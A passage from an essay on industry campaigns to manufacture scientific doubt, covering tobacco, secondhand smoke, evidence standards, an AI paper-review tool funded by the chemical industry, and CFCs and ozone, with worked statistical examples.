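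Scientific merit did not always decide which research the Council funded. In 1978 its legal counsel advised against funding a study of how nicotine affects the central nervous system, a subject closely related to addiction. Sommers protested that the organisation should rename itself the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research". The Council funded the study two months later, and the companies cited this as evidence of the Council's independence. From 1966 to 1990 the companies also paid for "Special Projects" through the Council, whose scientific board had no say in them. The companies described the purpose of these projects as "litigation and regulatory".

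### Why "more research is needed" stays true

The Council also paid a laboratory, Microbiological Associates, to expose mice to cigarette smoke. In January 1979 Thomas Osdene, a Philip Morris scientist, complained in a memo that the programme's main mission seemed to be "to prove that smoking causes cancer". The following year the Council's board turned down a third long-term study. Philip Morris USA and its co-defendants later argued that nobody had shown the board ever saw Osdene's memo. They said the board had a scientific reason for its decision, because the first study had failed to produce lung cancer and the second seemed unlikely to. In 1986 the laboratory's scientists reported that smoke was weakly carcinogenic in mouse lungs after all. The companies objected in their brief that this finding did not meet the usual 0.05 standard of statistical significance.

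Experiments on mice left a need for more research whatever they found. If the mice stayed healthy, scientists still lacked an animal model of the disease, and if they got cancer, the effect was weak and might not apply to people. Even a perfect experiment would have left open which chemicals in smoke do the damage and why most heavy smokers never get lung cancer. These are good questions and scientists should study them. But some questions will always remain, so officials can't decide whether to wait based on whether there are any left.

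Waiting makes sense only if a likely result would change the decision. A legislator considering a warning label has no reason to wait for a five-year study to find the most dangerous chemical in tar, because the case for the label is the same whichever chemical it is. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* (de Camargo, 2026) lists "impossible expectations", such as 100% certainty, among tactics for undermining scientific consensus.

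### Fisher's hidden trait

The most serious scientific objection came from R. A. Fisher, who had invented much of modern statistics. From 1957 he argued that an association between smoking and lung cancer did not show that one caused the other. A person's genes might incline them both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. If so, giving up cigarettes would not reduce their risk. Fisher offered some evidence for the first part of his idea, that genes influence smoking, since identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins did.

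Fisher smoked a pipe and was a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, but his argument was sound, though limited. Nobody had randomly assigned people to smoke, so smokers might differ from non-smokers in some way that researchers hadn't measured. The argument also helped anyone who wanted to delay, because an unmeasured trait is hard to rule out.

By then researchers no longer had to rely on patients' memories. In a cohort study, they record people's habits first and then track who falls ill. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn had followed about 188,000 American men for 44 months and found that regular cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at roughly ten times the rate of men who had never smoked.

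The statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues, including Hammond and Wynder, answered Fisher in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959). They showed that if smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and a hidden trait rather than smoking is the cause, that trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

The proof is short. Let *s* be the share of smokers who have the trait and *n* the smaller share of non-smokers who have it. People with the trait have a lung cancer risk of *a*, and people without it have a lower risk of *b*. If smoking has no effect of its own, then:

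- smokers' average risk is *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*
- non-smokers' average risk is *n* × *a* + (1 − *n*) × *b*

Raising *b* brings these two averages closer together, because people without the trait make up a larger share of the non-smokers. The ratio between the averages is therefore largest when *b* is zero, meaning that nobody without the trait gets lung cancer. The ratio is then *s* / *n*, so the trait can never make smokers' risk look more than *s* / *n* times as high as non-smokers'.

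Here is what that means if 10% of non-smokers have the trait:

| Share of smokers with the trait | Apparent risk ratio if the trait multiplies risk by 10 | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.8 | 9 |

Even a trait that multiplied the risk by ten and was nine times as common among smokers would explain only about half of the association. To explain all of it, a trait would have to multiply the risk by at least nine, because the gap in risk between two mixed groups can't exceed the gap between people who have the trait and people who don't. No more than 11% of non-smokers could have a trait that is nine times as common among smokers, since nine times 12% is more than 100%.

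Fisher's twin data did not come close to showing this. The data suggested that genes influence smoking, which is compatible with a gene that is only 1.2 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Such a gene could make smokers' risk appear at most 20% higher than nonsmokers'.

After Cornfield and his colleagues' work, a doubter had to claim that everyone had missed a cause of lung cancer as powerful as smoking appeared to be and nine times as common among smokers. That is much harder to believe than the vague claim that some hidden trait might explain the link, since hidden traits are everywhere. Their argument did not prove that no suitable trait exists, and their bound would be weaker if researchers had overestimated the ninefold difference in risk.

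The trait would also have to explain why lung cancer had increased enormously within a few decades, which is too fast for a change in people's genes, and why smokers who quit had lower risks than those who continued. An official who set the evidence threshold by weighing the two possible errors could act on this evidence while still giving Fisher's explanation some probability. But if the official wanted every alternative explanation eliminated first, no further observational study would have been enough.

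Later research found that Fisher was right about a small part of the association. In 2008, three teams identified inherited variants near genes for nicotine receptors that are linked to both heavy smoking and lung cancer, but each copy raises the odds of lung cancer by only about 30%. In 2017, Jacob Hjelmborg and colleagues reported a more direct test using Nordic twin registers. When only one of two identical twins had smoked, the smoker developed lung cancer at about five times the rate of the other, despite having the same genes.

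### The 1964 report

In 1962 Luther Terry, the US Surgeon General, set up a committee of ten scientists to review the evidence. He let the tobacco industry's trade association and several health organisations reject any candidate, and he excluded people who had already taken a public position. This made it hard for the companies to call the committee biased when it published *Smoking and Health* on 11 January 1964.

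The members combined three kinds of evidence: animal experiments, clinical and autopsy studies, and studies of populations. They wrote that statistical methods "cannot establish proof of a causal relationship", and that deciding whether an association is causal is a matter of judgement. To guide that judgement they used five criteria, and for lung cancer they found the following:

- **Consistency.** Twenty-nine case-control studies and seven cohort studies had found the association.
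- **Strength.** Average male smokers had about nine to ten times the risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers at least twenty times.
- **Specificity.** Smoking predicted lung cancer very well. It also predicted several other diseases, which critics held against the causal explanation, but the committee did not think that a cause must have only one effect.
- **Timing.** People smoked for years before they became ill.
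- **Coherence.** The explanation fitted what else was known. Lung cancer had become common after cigarettes did, risk rose with the amount smoked, and autopsies found abnormal cells in smokers' airways.

None of these is conclusive by itself. A hidden trait could produce a consistent association, for example, but by Cornfield's reasoning it would need to be twenty times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers. It would also have to account for the autopsies and the lower risk among people who quit. An alternative becomes less probable, though still possible, with each independent fact it has to explain. The committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and that its effect far outweighed that of all other factors. It said the data for women pointed the same way.

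The committee treated heart disease differently. Smokers died of it more often, but the members did not think anyone had proved a causal role. They still considered it more prudent to assume one "than to suspend judgment until no uncertainty remains". They openly required less evidence to protect the public than to declare a scientific fact.

Britain's Royal College of Physicians had published a similar report in 1962. *Inhaling Democracy*, a history of cigarette advertising and health education in West Germany, treats the two reports as the point when the risks of smoking were generally established internationally.

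### Warnings that said "may be"

Within weeks of the report, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, proposed that cigarette packs and advertisements should state that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer. Congress overrode it with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required a milder label, "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", from 1 January 1966. The Act also stopped the Commission from requiring any warning in advertisements until the middle of 1969. The words "may be" made the danger sound uncertain, although the scientific committee had reached a firm conclusion about lung cancer.

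A second act, signed in 1970, changed the label to say that the Surgeon General had determined that smoking "is dangerous to your health", and banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio starting 2 January 1971. The first label came more than fifteen years after Doll and Hill's first paper, and the broadcasting ban more than twenty years after it. The Food and Drug Administration did not gain general authority over cigarettes until 2009.

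Research funding also continued. In 1964 the American Medical Association accepted $10 million from cigarette companies to study smoking and health. In *Blowing Smoke*, an exhibition about the legacy of the 1964 Surgeon General's report, the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society accuses government, universities, foundations and health organisations of being addicted to money for "endless research, not action".

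Weatherall and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from the history alone how much of the delay the campaign caused. Smoking was part of ordinary life, including for doctors and legislators, and the industry made large political contributions, so change might have been slow even without a research committee. This uncertainty is one reason they built a mathematical model of the strategy.

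### *United States v. Philip Morris*

The US Department of Justice sued the major cigarette companies and two industry organisations on 22 September 1999, under a law designed to fight organised crime. The government had to prove that the defendants had deceived the public on purpose, so it needed evidence of what they privately believed.

In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, wrote in an internal review of the research that clinical data tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. Eleven months later his employer signed the "Frank Statement", which claimed there was "no proof" that smoking causes lung cancer and declared a belief that cigarettes were "not injurious to health". Teague's view is strictly compatible with the claim about proof, but much harder to reconcile with the declared belief. In 1958 three scientists from the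 British industry toured American laboratories, including those of the cigarette companies, and reported internally that with one exception everyone they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer.

Judge Gladys Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, ruled for the government on most of its claims. She found that the companies had begun a joint campaign in the 1950s to deny and distort the link between smoking and disease, even though they recognised it in their own documents. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, whose sister organisation joined the case against the companies, quotes her as writing that they had known many of the facts for at least 50 years and had denied them "with enormous skill and sophistication". According to CNNMoney (2006), she also criticised the companies' lawyers for playing an "absolutely central role" in creating and maintaining the scheme. In a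 later ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016), she recalled a nine-month trial, over 4,000 findings of fact and "overwhelming evidence".

Some of Kessler's findings favoured the companies. She accepted that scientists did not reach a consensus until 1964, so the sponsors of the "Frank Statement" were right that the authorities disagreed. But she objected that the companies used this disagreement to cast doubt on evidence they took seriously in private.

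Philip Morris USA and its co-defendants argued that they had kept every promise in the "Frank Statement", and that their public statements were good-faith opinions. They denied that anyone had specifically intended to defraud smokers, or that the statements had mattered to people's decisions to buy cigarettes. They also found the accusations inconsistent, because the government said both that they had denied cigarettes were dangerous and that they had falsely marketed low-tar cigarettes as less dangerous than others.

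That last point is weaker than it looks, because a company can tell the public that nobody has proved any harm and also sell a "light" brand to people who worry anyway. Both messages give a smoker a reason not to quit. The argument about kept promises is stronger, since the Council did pay for a great deal of real science. But good research by grant recipients does not justify what the companies said about smoking and disease.

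An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009. The Council for Tobacco Research had already closed under a 1998 settlement with the states, and *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes that Kessler barred the companies from re-creating it in any form. She also ordered them to publish corrections on five subjects, including the health effects of smoking, addiction and secondhand smoke. The companies appealed for years, and the corrections ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

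## Secondhand smoke and the rules of evidence

By the 1980s the cigarette companies also faced evidence that their product harmed people who didn't smoke. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama linked secondhand smoke to lung cancer among the non-smoking wives of Japanese smokers, and in 1986 the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences both concluded that it causes disease. If employers and restaurants banned smoking, people would smoke less and sales would fall.

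The companies began with their old method of keeping the science in dispute. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* quotes notes from a 1988 industry meeting in London about a proposal to form teams of scientists around the world "to keep the controversy alive". In the 1990s Philip Morris also tried to change how much evidence regulators should require, for cigarette smoke and everything else.

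### A relative risk of 1.19

The EPA's *Respiratory Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (1992) attributed about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers to secondhand smoke. The agency classified the smoke as a Group A carcinogen, its category for substances known to cause cancer in people. It pooled eleven American studies of women who had never smoked and found that those married to smokers had 1.19 times the lung cancer risk of the others. This ratio, called the relative risk, is between 10 and 20 for smokers themselves.

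The 90% confidence interval ran from 1.04 to 1.35. If it had included 1, the data would have been compatible with no effect. Critics pointed out that most researchers use 95% intervals, which are wider, and accused EPA of lowering the level to get the result it wanted. The complaint was common enough that *Setting the Record Straight*, the agency's reply to critics, devoted a section to it.

The agency reasoned that it was testing for an effect in only one direction, since nobody seriously thought that secondhand smoke prevents cancer. A 90% interval leaves 5% at each end, so if the smoke had no effect, a lower limit above 1 would turn up by chance only 5% of the time, which is the usual standard. The choice also mattered less than the argument about it suggests, because the 95% interval calculated from the published figures is about 1.02 to 1.39, which still barely excludes 1.

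In 1993 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a critique that accused the agency of manipulating data and ignoring chemical analyses. It also published a reply in which defenders of the report explained that the agency had called the smoke a carcinogen based on all the evidence, not on the interval, and had pooled the studies only to estimate the number of deaths. Secondhand smoke contains the same carcinogens that smokers inhale, and studies of smokers had found no safe dose. Of the 30 studies available worldwide, 24 found a higher risk among women married to smokers. If the smoke were harmless and the studies unbiased, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 1,400 times.

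Bias was the critics' best argument, because a weak association is much easier to explain away than a strong one. By Cornfield's reasoning, a hidden trait could account for the ninefold risk among smokers only if it was at least nine times as common among them as among nonsmokers. A much smaller difference could account for a relative risk of 1.19. Suppose some unhealthy habit doubles the risk of lung cancer. If 55% of smokers' wives have the habit and 30% of other women do, the habit alone will produce a relative risk of 1.19. Misreporting was another possible source of bias, because some women who say they never smoked used to smoke, and such women are more likely to have married smokers. EPA corrected for this, but nobody could be sure that the correction was exactly right.

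Bero reports that the agency improved its draft in response to valid criticisms from the companies, but that the volume of industry comments probably delayed its release.

In a July 1994 newspaper advertisement, Philip Morris (1994) asked why EPA had left out a large American study that found "no overall statistically significant link" between secondhand smoke and lung cancer. The description fits a Missouri study that Ross Brownson and colleagues had published in November 1992, weeks before the agency finished its report. They found no overall increase in risk, but they did find a higher risk among the most heavily exposed women. Contrary to the impression the advertisement gave, they concluded that their study and other recent ones suggested a small but consistent danger.

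The industry also sued, and in 1998 a federal judge in North Carolina, William Osteen, threw out the report's findings on lung cancer. He ruled that the agency had broken the procedures Congress set for it, decided on its conclusion in advance and chosen its data selectively. He also believed that a 95% interval would have included 1. An appeals court reversed him in 2002, ruling that courts had no power to review the report because it was not a regulation. No higher court ever ruled on the statistics.

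### The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition

On 17 February 1993, weeks after the report appeared, Ellen Merlo of Philip Morris sent her superior the results of a brainstorming session about it. SourceWatch's *Junk Science (Doc Index)* transcribes part of her memo. The company's main aims were to discredit the report and to get the agency to adopt a risk assessment standard covering "all products".

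A cigarette company had reason to demand better science on all products because few people would have supported special treatment for tobacco. The broader demand could attract companies from many industries, along with scientists who had no interest in cigarettes and good reasons to dislike sloppy research.

Philip Morris and the public relations firm APCO set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC) the same year. *Constructing “Sound Science” and “Good Epidemiology”* (Ong and Glantz, 2001) puts the cost of the coalition's first 24 weeks at about $320,000. TASSC presented itself as a grassroots organisation of scientists and policymakers, with Garrey Carruthers, a former governor of New Mexico, as its public face. DeSmog's *The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC)* quotes the launch plan, which aimed to prepare a mobilisation that would "assist Phillip Morris with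 its issues nationally and in target states". Secondhand smoke was only one of the coalition's examples of unsound science. APCO also looked for other donors, whose money would help conceal the source of most of the funds.

Stanton Glantz was not a neutral historian of these events. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how the industry used advertising, lawsuits and pressure on Congress to try to silence him between 1988 and 1998. But his account of the coalition rests mainly on internal Philip Morris and APCO documents, and the launch plan would be hard to interpret differently.

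### What a cut-off at two leaves out

In Europe, where governments had not yet restricted smoking in public places, Philip Morris took up a set of "Good Epidemiology Practices" that the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade group, had drawn up. According to UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001), the company was connected to seemingly independent seminars on these practices in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China between 1994 and 2000. Samet and Burke (2001), in *Turning Science Into Junk*, found little wrong with the practices themselves but objected to how the company intended to use them.

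Philip Morris wanted to add a rule that regulators disregard any association with a relative risk of 2 or less. *The Science for Profit Model*, an analysis of how corporations influence science, gives the relative risks from secondhand smoke as about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, so the rule would have excluded both associations.

The threshold of 2 comes from American injury law, where a sick person must show that an exposure more likely than not caused their illness. If an exposure doubles the risk, half the cases among exposed people would have happened anyway, so some courts have asked for a relative risk above 2. That rule helps decide who gets compensation, but a regulator considering a ban on smoking in offices only needs to know roughly how many people the smoke makes ill, not which ones.

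The number of extra deaths depends on three things:

extra deaths = people exposed × their risk without the exposure × (relative risk − 1)

The cut-off applies only to the last of these three. The following comparison uses invented round numbers for the populations and baseline risks, but the relative risks for smoke are the ones above.

| Hazard | People exposed | Deaths a year without the exposure | Relative risk | Extra deaths a year | Above the cut-off? |
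|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory solvent, one cancer | 10,000 | 1 | 3 | 2 | yes |
| Secondhand smoke, lung cancer | 50 million | 5,000 | 1.2 | 1,000 | no |
| Secondhand smoke, heart disease | 50 million | 100,000 | 1.3 | 30,000 | no |

Under the rule, a regulator could act to prevent 2 deaths but would have to ignore 31,000. Most of the 31,000 are from heart disease, which is so common that even a modest increase in risk causes many deaths.

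The cut-off also differs from an ordinary evidence threshold in that better evidence can't satisfy it. With ten times as much data of the same kind, EPA's 90% interval would have shrunk to about 1.14 to 1.24. The agency would have been far surer that the association was real, but the relative risk would still have been 1.19. More data might eventually give an official 99% certainty, but it will never raise a hazard's true relative risk from 1.2 to a required 2.

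Small associations can easily arise by accident, so a regulator could sensibly ask for more support before believing them, such as agreement across several study designs, a risk that rises with exposure, or a known biological mechanism. Philip Morris's threshold would have ruled out small associations regardless of such support.

The company had in mind a large European study of secondhand smoke that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had begun in 1988. In 1998 the agency reported that lung cancer risk was 16% higher for people married to smokers and 17% higher for people exposed at work. Neither increase was statistically significant by itself, and some newspapers reported that the study had found no danger. But both were close to the EPA's figure of 19%, as one would expect if the true increase is near that.

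Phillips (2007), in *Warning*, saw anti-tobacco activists as a greater threat to epidemiology than industry. He had helped invite papers about political interference in the field and expected reports about industry and government, but every submission complained about such activists. He accused influential activists of attacking legitimate scientists whose findings on secondhand smoke they disliked. A few submissions are too little evidence to show how common the problem is, but a finding of no effect should get the same examination as a finding of harm, rather than being dismissed out of hostility to its author.

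### Cigarette packs and the perfect study

In 2012, when the UK government consulted on requiring all cigarettes to be sold in standardised packs without brand imagery, British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco International asked for something equally hard to supply. A review of 37 studies, commissioned by the Department of Health, had found strong evidence that such packs were less appealing and made health warnings more effective. *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* examines how the two companies responded.

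The tobacco companies objected that the studies did not measure real purchases and smoking under standardised packaging. No study could have done so, because no country had introduced the policy when the consultation began. The companies were asking for evidence that only the policy could produce, and treating its absence as a reason against the policy. One of their experts suggested that the ideal study would randomly assign whole cities to standardised or branded packs over a long period, although people and packs would travel between cities. When Australia became the first country to introduce the policy, the companies had already prepared the argument that markets differ and results might not transfer.

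Experts for Japan Tobacco International reviewed 23 of the studies one at a time and judged every one flawed and unreliable. All 23 had results favourable to standardised packs, and the Department's reviewers had rated 21 as medium quality and two as high. One submission argued that combining flawed studies doesn't help, just as a student who fails several exams is no better off than one who fails a single exam.

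The comparison is wrong for studies with different weaknesses. Suppose an official thinks standardised packs are as likely to work as not, then reads six independent studies. Each study's results are three times as likely if the packs work as if they don't. Any one study would raise the official's estimate that the packs work from 50% to 75%, which leaves plenty of doubt. All six together multiply the odds by 3 six times, to 729 to 1, or more than 99.8%. An official who judges each study alone and throws it out as inconclusive stays at 50%.

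That arithmetic fails if the studies share a flaw, because their consistent results may reflect only the flaw. Another of the experts made this better point, but the studies of packs included surveys, experimental auctions, eye-tracking and focus groups. Smokers might answer a survey the way they think researchers want, but it's much harder to see how the same wish would direct their eye movements or make them bid less of their own money.

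The companies also overwhelmed officials with long submissions. The four largest submitted 1,521 pages between them. An experienced researcher needed 26 working days to analyse 105 pages, and at that speed half of the total would take more than eight months. Some errors were found only when somebody checked the original source. For instance, British American Tobacco noted that none of the main reasons people gave for quitting in one survey involved packaging, but the survey had not offered packaging as an answer.

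The government said it would wait to see what happened in Australia, citing doubts about the evidence. Four months later it ordered another review. Parliament approved standardised packs in 2015, and in 2016 the High Court rejected the industry's challenge.

### American rules about evidence

In the United States, Congress, the courts and presidents have set general rules about the evidence that agencies may use. An early one came from the Supreme Court's benzene decision of 1980. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the workplace air limit for benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1, mostly on the assumption that no level was safe. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, held that the agency first had to find that existing exposures posed a "significant risk". He suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death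 would not qualify, but that one in a thousand might well.

Stevens's test stops an agency from spending large sums to remove trivial risks, but it doesn't require scientific certainty. It also takes into account the absolute size of a risk, which the cut-off at 2 does not. On the invented figures above, fifty years of exposure to secondhand smoke adds a lung cancer risk of about one in a thousand, the level Stevens thought might be significant. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the test leaves workers exposed to dangers that scientists can't yet measure. OSHA restored the lower limit in 1987, after employees had worked under the old one for seven more years.

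In 1998, an amendment by Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama let people use freedom-of-information requests to obtain data from federally funded research. It followed a dispute over the Six Cities study, in which Harvard researchers had linked fine particles in the air to higher death rates. Critics wanted the raw data, and they had a good case, since the public had paid for the work and other analysts might find mistakes. But the researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality, so they instead gave the data to the Health Effects Institute, which EPA and carmakers fund jointly. The institute's reanalysis in 2000 largely confirmed their findings. But the amendment does not require companies to share data from studies they fund themselves, which is a notable gap.

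The Data Quality Act, two paragraphs in a spending bill of December 2000, requires agencies to ensure the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of information they publish and lets affected parties request corrections. James Tozzi, the former budget official whom critics had accused of "paralysis by analysis", helped to draft it. He had earlier worked on the good-epidemiology programme for Philip Morris. Annamaria Baba and colleagues found in *Legislating “Sound Science”* (2005) that the tobacco industry had worked through third parties to promote both this law and the data-access amendment.

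The right to correct official errors causes trouble when people disagree about what counts as an error, though the right itself is hard to oppose and anyone can use it, including environmental groups. In 2002 Tozzi's organisation and farm groups petitioned EPA over the weedkiller atrazine, which some experiments had linked to hormone disruption in frogs. They argued that the agency, which had no officially validated test for hormone effects, could not rely on such findings until it had one. In 2003 EPA allowed atrazine to stay on the market and said that hormone disruption was not yet a legitimate basis for regulation.

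EPA's transparency rule, issued in January 2021, required officials to give greater weight to studies whose dose and response data were available for others to check. Supporters argued that the public should be able to verify the science behind expensive regulations. Opponents replied that many of the best pollution studies depend on private medical records, and that people in older studies could no longer give permission to release their records. A federal judge in Montana found that EPA had wrongly made the rule effective immediately, and on 1 February he set it aside at the new administration's request.

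Even a rule that discounts studies without regard to their results can favour one side. Suppose three of the six studies in the cigarette pack example can't release their data for reasons unrelated to what they found. Excluding them lowers the odds from 729:1 to 27:1, and the official's confidence from above 99.8% to about 96%. An official who wants 99% would then keep the default instead of acting. The reanalysis of the Six Cities study suggests a better arrangement, in which a trusted group checks confidential data and the agency keeps the evidence.

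President Trump's executive order of 23 May 2025, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", cites well-known failures to replicate published findings. It directs federal agencies to use science that is, among other things, reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, and free of conflicts of interest. Few scientists would object to these standards. The order also directs agencies to consider the weight of the evidence, which should make them count consistency across studies. Thousands of researchers still signed an open letter against it, mainly because it puts political appointees in charge of deciding when scientists have broken the rules and of correcting their work. An appointee who dislikes a conclusion can nearly always find some uncertainty that the researchers might have discussed at greater length.

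### An automated reviewer

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose guidelines Philip Morris had adapted, became the American Chemistry Council in 2000. It has funded a tool that uses artificial intelligence to criticise epidemiological studies. The tool's developer, Louis Anthony (Tony) Cox, is a risk analyst who chaired EPA's scientific advisory committee on air quality during the first Trump administration.

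*An AI assistant to help review and improve causal reasoning* (Cox, 2023) describes a fixed script that feeds a paper to ChatGPT section by section. The script has ChatGPT identify the paper's claims about what would happen if an exposure changed, then look for weaknesses in the study design, data analysis and results. ChatGPT reviews the discussion and abstract only after that, so that its advice on wording the conclusions reflects the problems it has already listed.

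Cox tried the tool on a study by Xiao Wu and colleagues of 68.5 million older Americans, which found that reducing fine particles by 10 micrograms per cubic metre lowered the risk of death by 6 to 7%. The tool listed potential selection bias, potential errors in measuring exposure and potential confounding, and called for a "more measured policy recommendation". These are reasonable concerns, but they apply to nearly every observational study, and the summary table doesn't estimate whether any of them is large enough to explain the result. Cornfield's answer to Fisher was useful because it provided such an estimate.

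How Cox questioned ChatGPT also affected its verdict. When Cox first discussed the study's design and the standard criteria for causation with ChatGPT, it concluded that the study provided strong evidence that particles increase mortality. Its comments became more critical when Cox asked more probing questions about individual sections. Some of that criticism is what a closer reading should produce, but a script that asks only for weaknesses will produce a list of them even for a good paper.

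Cox presents the tool as help for authors who want to improve their reasoning before publication, and possibly for reviewers and editors if everyone involved consents. The American Chemistry Council says its purpose is to separate facts and verifiable observations from assumptions and judgements. According to *New AI tool raises concerns over industry's ability to sow doubt*, Environmental Health News' summary of Dharna Noor's 2025 Guardian article on the project, critics fear that the tool will automate the industry's long-standing tactics and weaken protection against pollutants. This concern deserves to be taken seriously partly because the cigarette companies had to pay experts to write their 1,521 pages, whereas a program could produce as many objections in an afternoon, and officials would still have to check them.

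Cox's position on particles is unusual. The Center for Public Integrity reports that most researchers no longer debate whether this pollution is dangerous. *Invisible exposure, visible harm*, a 2026 review of air pollution and heart disease, accepts that confounding can distort observational studies in either direction. It bases the case for causation on agreement between those studies, experiments on animals and human volunteers, and evidence from places where people lived longer after pollution fell. A tool that reads one paper at a time will miss that agreement. *Seven mistakes and potential solutions in epidemiology* argues more broadly that algorithms are poorly suited to causal reasoning, and that researchers sometimes understate the case for causation as well as overstate it.

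*An AI assistant for critically assessing and synthesizing clusters of journal articles* (Cox, 2025) describes a successor that compares several papers with conflicting claims, which could meet part of this objection. Cox himself made the published assessments of both versions, though the Council says a pilot study has begun to evaluate the first one formally. A good test would use pairs of papers with identical methods, one reporting harm and the other reporting none. If the tool finds more faults in the papers that report harm, it is biased. Even if it treats both alike, someone would still have to check whether it can tell a fatal flaw from a trivial one.

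## Ozone and the demand for a measured effect

CFCs and leaded gasoline both came out of General Motors research that Thomas Midgley worked on. CFCs were cheap, and because they were non-toxic, they were much safer in a kitchen refrigerator than earlier coolants. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foam insulation and the cleaning of electronics. By the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. DuPont's doubts about the science helped delay controls for years, but governments eventually banned CFCs, and by then DuPont itself was calling for a phase-out.

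### Why the damage outlasts the emissions

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the air. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what would eventually happen to them. They published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974:

1. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere, and rain doesn't wash them out, so air currents slowly carry them up to the stratosphere.
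2. High in the stratosphere, strong ultraviolet light breaks the molecules apart and releases chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone, which has three. This leaves ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide.
4. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom. The two oxygen atoms pair up, and the chlorine is free to attack more ozone.

A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules because it survives each cycle of reactions. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so losing it would harm people's health.

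Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs last between 40 and 150 years in the atmosphere. If a gas lasts 100 years on average, about 1% of it breaks down each year, so the amount in the air would take 46 years to fall by 37% after all emissions stopped. Americans' blood lead fell by the same percentage in four years as refiners used less lead.

Because of this, waiting for measured damage allows much more damage to follow. Suppose constant emissions of the gas would eventually destroy 7% of the ozone, and scientists can't distinguish a loss from natural variation until it reaches 2%. They would detect the loss about 34 years after emissions began. Even if every country banned the gas that same day, about 85% of the total damage would still be to come, if the total is the sum of the ozone missing in each year.

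### DuPont's promise

DuPont responded to Molina and Rowland by urging Congress and regulators to wait two or three years while chemical companies spent $3–5 million on academic research into their theory, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's strategy. DuPont also warned that industries connected to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the economy and employed over 200,000 Americans. Controls would cause losses that large only if all those industries closed, but a refrigerator factory, for example, might switch to another coolant.

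In a *New York Times* advertisement on 30 June 1975, Du Pont said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. The quotations come from *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper hostile to the company. Kehoe had made much the same promise about leaded gasoline fifty years earlier. Neither Du Pont nor Kehoe said how strong the evidence had to be or who would judge it, so Du Pont could keep selling CFCs until it was satisfied.

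The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, which had helped the cigarette companies, also worked for CFC makers. According to Pacific Standard's *The Doubt Makers*, the firm sent a British pollution researcher named Scorer on a speaking tour of the United States. He dismissed the case against CFCs as "a number of theories" and complained that people had "gone mad over this business of monitoring things". His complaint conflicted with the industry's own demand for measurements. The physicist Fred Singer, who later disputed climate findings, made similar arguments about ozone for years.

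DuPont had a more serious case for waiting. It later explained in a position statement that the theory predicted only gradual depletion, and that research would probably answer the main questions fairly soon. World production had stopped growing, and measurements showed no persistent change in total global ozone. The company reasoned that there was time to do the research without harming anyone.

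In 1975 this was a reasonable argument for a short wait. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the basic theory but still recommended waiting up to two years before imposing controls. Once the first research had supported the theory, DuPont needed a new reason to wait, and it increasingly argued that no depletion had been observed. In 1979 it said that "no ozone depletion has ever been detected", according to the Greenpeace paper.

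### The aerosol ban

Consumers moved faster than regulators. In June 1975 Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and New York required labels on them. In March 1978 federal agencies banned nearly all use of CFCs as spray propellants, and the restrictions took full effect the following spring.

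Officials banned CFCs in sprays before anyone had measured a loss of ozone, which shows that they do not always need to see an effect before they act. The ban cost little because manufacturers could use a different propellant in a can of deodorant or sell the deodorant as a roll-on. Refrigerators had no good substitute for CFCs, so requiring less evidence to ban them in sprays than in refrigerators was justified.

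### Estimates that rose and fell

In 1980 EPA proposed to extend controls on CFCs to other uses. DuPont, other producers and companies that used CFCs formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the proposal. Smith (1998) divides DuPont's conduct into three phases and describes the company as leading the industry's opposition from 1975 to 1986.

The National Academy's own reports gave the Alliance a good argument. The Academy kept estimating how much ozone would eventually disappear if CFC emissions stayed roughly constant, and the answer kept changing:

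| Report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7%, with a range of 2 to 20% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% |

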